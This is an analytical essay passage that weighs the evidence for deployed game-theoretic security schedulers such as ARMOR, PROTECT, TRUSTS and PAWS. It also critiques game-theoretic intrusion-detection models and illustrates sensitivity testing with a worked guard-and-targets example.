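Most of the published evaluation compares ARMOR with schedules that treat every location alike. In the model, three dog units on ARMOR's schedule did better than six assigned uniformly at random. For one Friday, the police's expected payoff was 1.37 with the three units and −1.47 with the six. But Pita and colleagues calculated both figures from the same payoffs used to produce ARMOR's schedule, so with equal numbers of dogs ARMOR's schedule had to score at least as well as the uniform one. The comparison shows how much weighting the locations helps if those payoffs are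 right. ARMOR's schedules also did better than uniform ones against volunteers in a laboratory game about stealing pirates' treasure.

Before ARMOR, the police set up one checkpoint a day and rotated it through the roads in a fixed order, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010). Anyone who wrote down the order could predict the next location. Choosing roads uniformly at random would have fixed that, so some of ARMOR's benefit probably had little to do with game theory.

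In January 2009, officers at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR found firearms in seven stops, including 22 guns in one stop. Perrault and colleagues report that seizures of firearms and drugs rose significantly after the police adopted the system. However, the security budget had also grown, and the police had begun running several checkpoints at once and moving them during the day. Officers running more checkpoints would find more guns even if the schedule were poor.

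### Air marshals, ferries and trains

The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a related program, IRIS, since 2009 to choose which tours of flights its marshals take. The Transportation Security Administration evaluated IRIS independently and found it useful, but Perrault and colleagues give no figures from that review.

The US Coast Guard uses PROTECT to plan patrols in Boston, New York and other ports, including escorts for ferries. Because ferries move, an attacker chooses a time as well as a place. After the Coast Guard adopted the program, its patrols became less predictable. It also reported more illicit activity without extra boats or crews, which makes this before-and-after comparison better than ARMOR's. Still, reports could have risen because patrols noticed more crime or because there was more crime. The evidence that patrols became less predictable is stronger, but it doesn't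 show how criminals responded.

Researchers had far more cases to count when they studied fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro. Their first schedules for inspectors failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, who then couldn't get back on schedule. As part of a project called TRUSTS, the researchers rebuilt the model to allow for interruptions and tested it over 21 days in 2013. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) says the test compared its schedules with random ones that officers improved using their knowledge of conditions on the day. The game-theoretic schedules did significantly better, with more captures, warnings and citations.

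Kraus, who took part in the trial, called TRUSTS the only one of these systems that anyone had truly evaluated in the field. But catching more fare dodgers does not show that fewer people dodged fares. People who skip a fare risk little and may decide on the spot, so the trial is weaker evidence about terrorists who watch an airport for months.

### Poachers' snares

In Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, 60 rangers once had to patrol almost 4,000 square kilometres. PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, helps rangers in such parks decide where to look for snares. It divides the park into squares one kilometre wide and estimates the chance of finding a snare in each, based on past patrols, animal density, land cover and slope. It then looks for routes that start and end at a patrol post and maximize the expected number of snares found.

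The program learns where poachers go from rangers' records, so experts don't have to estimate what poachers want. But the records are incomplete, because rangers find snares in few squares and miss some of the snares they walk past. For these reasons, an early version that used the subjective form of quantal response was only partly successful. A later version learned separately from light and heavy patrols, because finding nothing is stronger evidence that there are no snares when the search was thorough.

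In Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, researchers sent rangers to two rarely patrolled areas that the program had marked as likely hotspots. The rangers found three sets of snares in a month, a better result than in 91% of earlier months. In a second test, over eight months and 27 areas, they found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked where the predicted risk was high as where it was low.

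These are good tests of the predictions, but they don't show that poaching fell or that the program chose better areas than an experienced ranger would have. The number of snares found can also be a misleading measure of success, because rangers find fewer snares if their patrols scare poachers away.

### Ranking the evidence

The table lists the main results, starting with the weakest kind of evidence.

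| Evidence | System | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calculation within the model** | ARMOR | Three dog units beat six | Assumes that the payoffs are right |
| **Expert review** | ARMOR, IRIS | Reviewers found both useful | Experts can't see attacks that never happened |
| **Before-and-after comparison** | ARMOR | More guns and drugs seized | More checkpoints at the same time |
| **Before-and-after comparison** | PROTECT | Less predictable patrols, more illicit activity reported | Crime may have changed |
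| **Field test of predictions** | PAWS | Ten times as many snares per kilometre | No measure of poaching prevented |
| **Controlled field trial** | TRUSTS | More fare dodgers caught | Minor offence, no measure of deterrence |

Taylor and colleagues rate accuracy differently. They score game-theoretic analysis high because it is precise and repeatable, and mock attacks by security staff low because a single exercise may not be typical. But a precise calculation is still wrong if the payoffs are wrong, so game-theoretic analysis comes first in this table.

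The evidence that these systems work is weakest for those that protect against the worst attacks, because such attacks are rare. Suppose an airport would be attacked once every 20 years on average, and a new patrol schedule halves that rate. The chance of ten years without an attack is then 78% with the new schedule and 61% without it. Someone who initially thought the schedule was as likely to work as not should be only 56% sure that it works after ten years without an attack.

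Deterrence is even harder to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that people abandoned. Police could switch the system on and off and compare the results, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst. Mock attacks are less realistic as a test because some guards have to know about them in advance so that nobody gets hurt.

Long use of a system is indirect evidence of its value. The Los Angeles police used ARMOR for about ten years after the early evaluations, and the air marshals were still using IRIS in 2020. In 2018, Sinha and colleagues listed PROTECT as in use, and the Transportation Security Administration was evaluating a game-theoretic method for screening passengers. By then, researchers were testing similar models for traffic enforcement in Israel and for intercepting drugs in Chile and Argentina. In 2020, developers were adding PAWS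 to SMART, software that more than 800 protected areas use to record patrols, though not all of those areas necessarily use PAWS.

An organization may also keep such a system for reasons other than its effect on attackers. ARMOR saved the police from writing schedules by hand, and people are bad at making schedules random.

### Why there is less to show in information security

Pawlick and colleagues named ARMOR and IRIS as successes in physical security but found it difficult to identify any in cybersecurity. They noted that companies may use game-theoretic defences without publishing that they do. Several years later, Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) wrote in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* that, as far as they knew, practitioners rarely used game theory.

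Some tests have come closer to practice. Researchers at the US National Security Agency ran exercises in which professional attackers faced a network with decoys, while observers recorded what both sides did and why. The British decoy trials took place in 121 working organizations. These tests could show whether deception works, but not whether a game-theoretic model places decoys better than a competent administrator does, unless some participants used such a model and others did not.

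Pawlick and colleagues suggest two obstacles to adoption. First, some security professionals may be wary of defences that rely only on the attacker's ignorance, although game-theoretic defences often assume that the attacker already knows the defender's strategy. Second, network analysts are in short supply and have little time to work with academics. Pawlick and colleagues reply that better-designed alerts would leave analysts with fewer false alarms to investigate, which is a reasonable hope, though someone must first find time to build the system.

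Protecting an airport also differs from protecting a company's network. The airport had eight fixed terminals, one police force in charge of all of them, and good data on how many people were in each. A company's network changes whenever someone installs a program, and the company may not know about the weakness an intruder will use.

### Criticisms and partial remedies

Collins and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on intrusion detection, long-running intrusions, defences that keep changing the system, and the sharing of threat information. About three quarters of the models had only two players. Most assumed that the defender knows who the attacker is, what they want and every action they could take.

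These assumptions cause less trouble in economics, where an equilibrium often serves as a prediction. Firms may reach it by trial and error without anyone calculating it. But a security team wants to calculate its strategy in advance, so it needs to know the whole game.

Collins and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small game from a 2003 paper by Alpcan and Başar. In the game, an intrusion detection system either raises an alarm or doesn't, and a possible attacker either attacks or waits.

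| Defender's payoff, attacker's payoff | Attack | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **No alarm** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

Here a false alarm is a fifth as bad as a break-in, and Collins and colleagues object that nothing in the real world justifies that ratio. A deeper problem is that this is an inspection game, so the defender's equilibrium alarm rate depends only on the attacker's payoffs. The rate is 5/(5 + 1), or 83%, and it would be the same if a break-in were 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If the attacker gained 1 from a successful attack instead of 5, it would drop to 50%. A company can measure its own losses from false alarms and break-ins, but the recommended rate depends on two numbers that only the attacker knows.

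Collins and colleagues propose taking payoffs from real data where possible. Some models of changing defences already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, in which experts rate how severe a software flaw is and how easy it is to exploit. Some data on what exploits cost are also available. These sources help modellers estimate the cost of an attack and the damage it does, but provide little information about what a particular attacker wants. The choice of scoring method also matters, as it did in Rahman and colleagues' simulated network.

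Another remedy, proposed by Collins and colleagues, is for the modeller to list several possible groups of attackers, sets of abilities and sets of aims, and let the defender narrow them down from experience. Bayesian games already do some of this. In models of long-running intrusions, however, they usually allow only two possible sets of aims, and they require the defender to see the attacker's earlier moves, which a stealthy intruder tries to hide. FlipIt, by contrast, gives the defender no information at all, although most companies have at least some unreliable alerts.

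Many models also give an answer for one fixed set of numbers, with no rule for when to recalculate it. Some models of changing defences specify how often to use each network configuration but not when to switch between them. This is a serious omission for a company that has to write the switching program.

Collins and colleagues raise the familiar objection that people often do not act rationally to maximize their payoffs. Behavioural models partly answer this objection, but they need data on past attacks, so they also face the problem of missing knowledge.

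Nash equilibrium also gives no protection against attackers who change their strategies together. Stricter definitions rule out gains by groups, but Collins and colleagues point out that these let any set of players collude. That is too broad when some attackers want money and others serve a government. The models by Guo and colleagues and by Gholami and colleagues are more specific about who can work with whom, but they concern terrorists and poachers.

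The survey that Ferragut and colleagues quoted also criticized most models for scaling poorly to large systems. This criticism is easier to answer, because programs that add strategies as needed or merge similar ones can handle much larger games than before. For most companies, the bigger obstacle is probably missing data, such as what an intruder wants, which a faster program can't provide.

Collins and colleagues judged models by their assumptions and did not test how well the recommended strategies would perform. A strategy based on a false assumption can still work well. In one of Pita and colleagues' tests, ARMOR's checkpoint probabilities were the same whether one of two attacker types made up 10% or 90% of attackers, so the police could have been badly wrong about that share without affecting the schedule. A defender therefore needs to find out which errors would change the strategy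 and how much they would matter.

### Testing a recommended strategy

The guard with two targets can do this by hand. Target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 5, so the guard spends two thirds of the time at A and loses 3.33 on average. Suppose B is really worth 8. The attacker, who knows this, now always strikes B and gains

8 × 2/3 = 5.33.

A guard who knew the true value would make the two targets equally attractive:

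10(1 − p) = 8p, which gives p = 5/9 and a loss of 4.44.

The mistake therefore raises the loss by 0.89, or 20%. The opposite mistake is worse. If the guard plans for B to be worth 8 and it is really worth 5, the attacker strikes A and the guard loses 4.44, which is 33% more than the 3.33 it would have lost with the correct value.

If the guard knows only that B is worth between 5 and 8, the next step is to compare several strategies at both ends of that range.

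| Guard's time at A | Loss if B is worth 5 | Loss if B is worth 8 | Most that the guard could have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **67%** (best if B is worth 5) | 3.33 | 5.33 | 0.89 |
| **62%** (compromise) | 3.83 | 4.94 | 0.49 |
| **56%** (best if B is worth 8) | 4.44 | 4.44 | 1.11 |

The compromise is never more than 0.49 worse than the best strategy for the true value. A guard who cares only about the worst case should choose 56%, which never loses more than 4.44. The table doesn't determine which of these is preferable, but it shows how much loss another week of estimating B's value could prevent.

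How demanding a test is depends on which numbers the defender varies. If A and B were really worth 20 and 10, the guard should still spend two thirds of the time at A, because only the ratio counts. Taylor and colleagues multiplied all the police's losses from successful attacks by four and found that ARMOR's strategy hardly changed. This was a lenient test, because it kept the relative sizes of those losses the same and didn't change the attackers' payoffs, which determine where they strike. A harder test would raise one terminal's value to the attacker and leave the others unchanged. Taylor and colleagues' check on ties was more demanding. Even when the attacker broke every tie in the way worst for the police, the police's expected payoff with the dogs stayed much the same.

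The defender should also test for targets missing from the list. Suppose the guard has overlooked a side entrance, C, worth 6 to the attacker. The attacker goes there every time and gains 6. With C on the list, the guard could have spent 57% of the time at A, 14% at B and 29% at C, and lost only 4.29. Overlooking C raises the loss by 1.71, almost twice as much as undervaluing B did. Refining the values of A and B would not reveal this mistake, so it makes sense to have someone outside the team look for other ways in first.

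Finally, the guard may not be able to follow the plan, as the inspectors on the Los Angeles trains found. If other duties take up a random 10% of the guard's time, A is guarded only 60% of the time and B only 30%. The attacker strikes A, and the loss rises from 3.33 to 4. A guard who expects the interruptions should spend about 70% of the remaining time at A, which reduces the loss to 3.67. The defender could make this correction using a few weeks of records of where the guard actually was, without guessing anything about the attacker.
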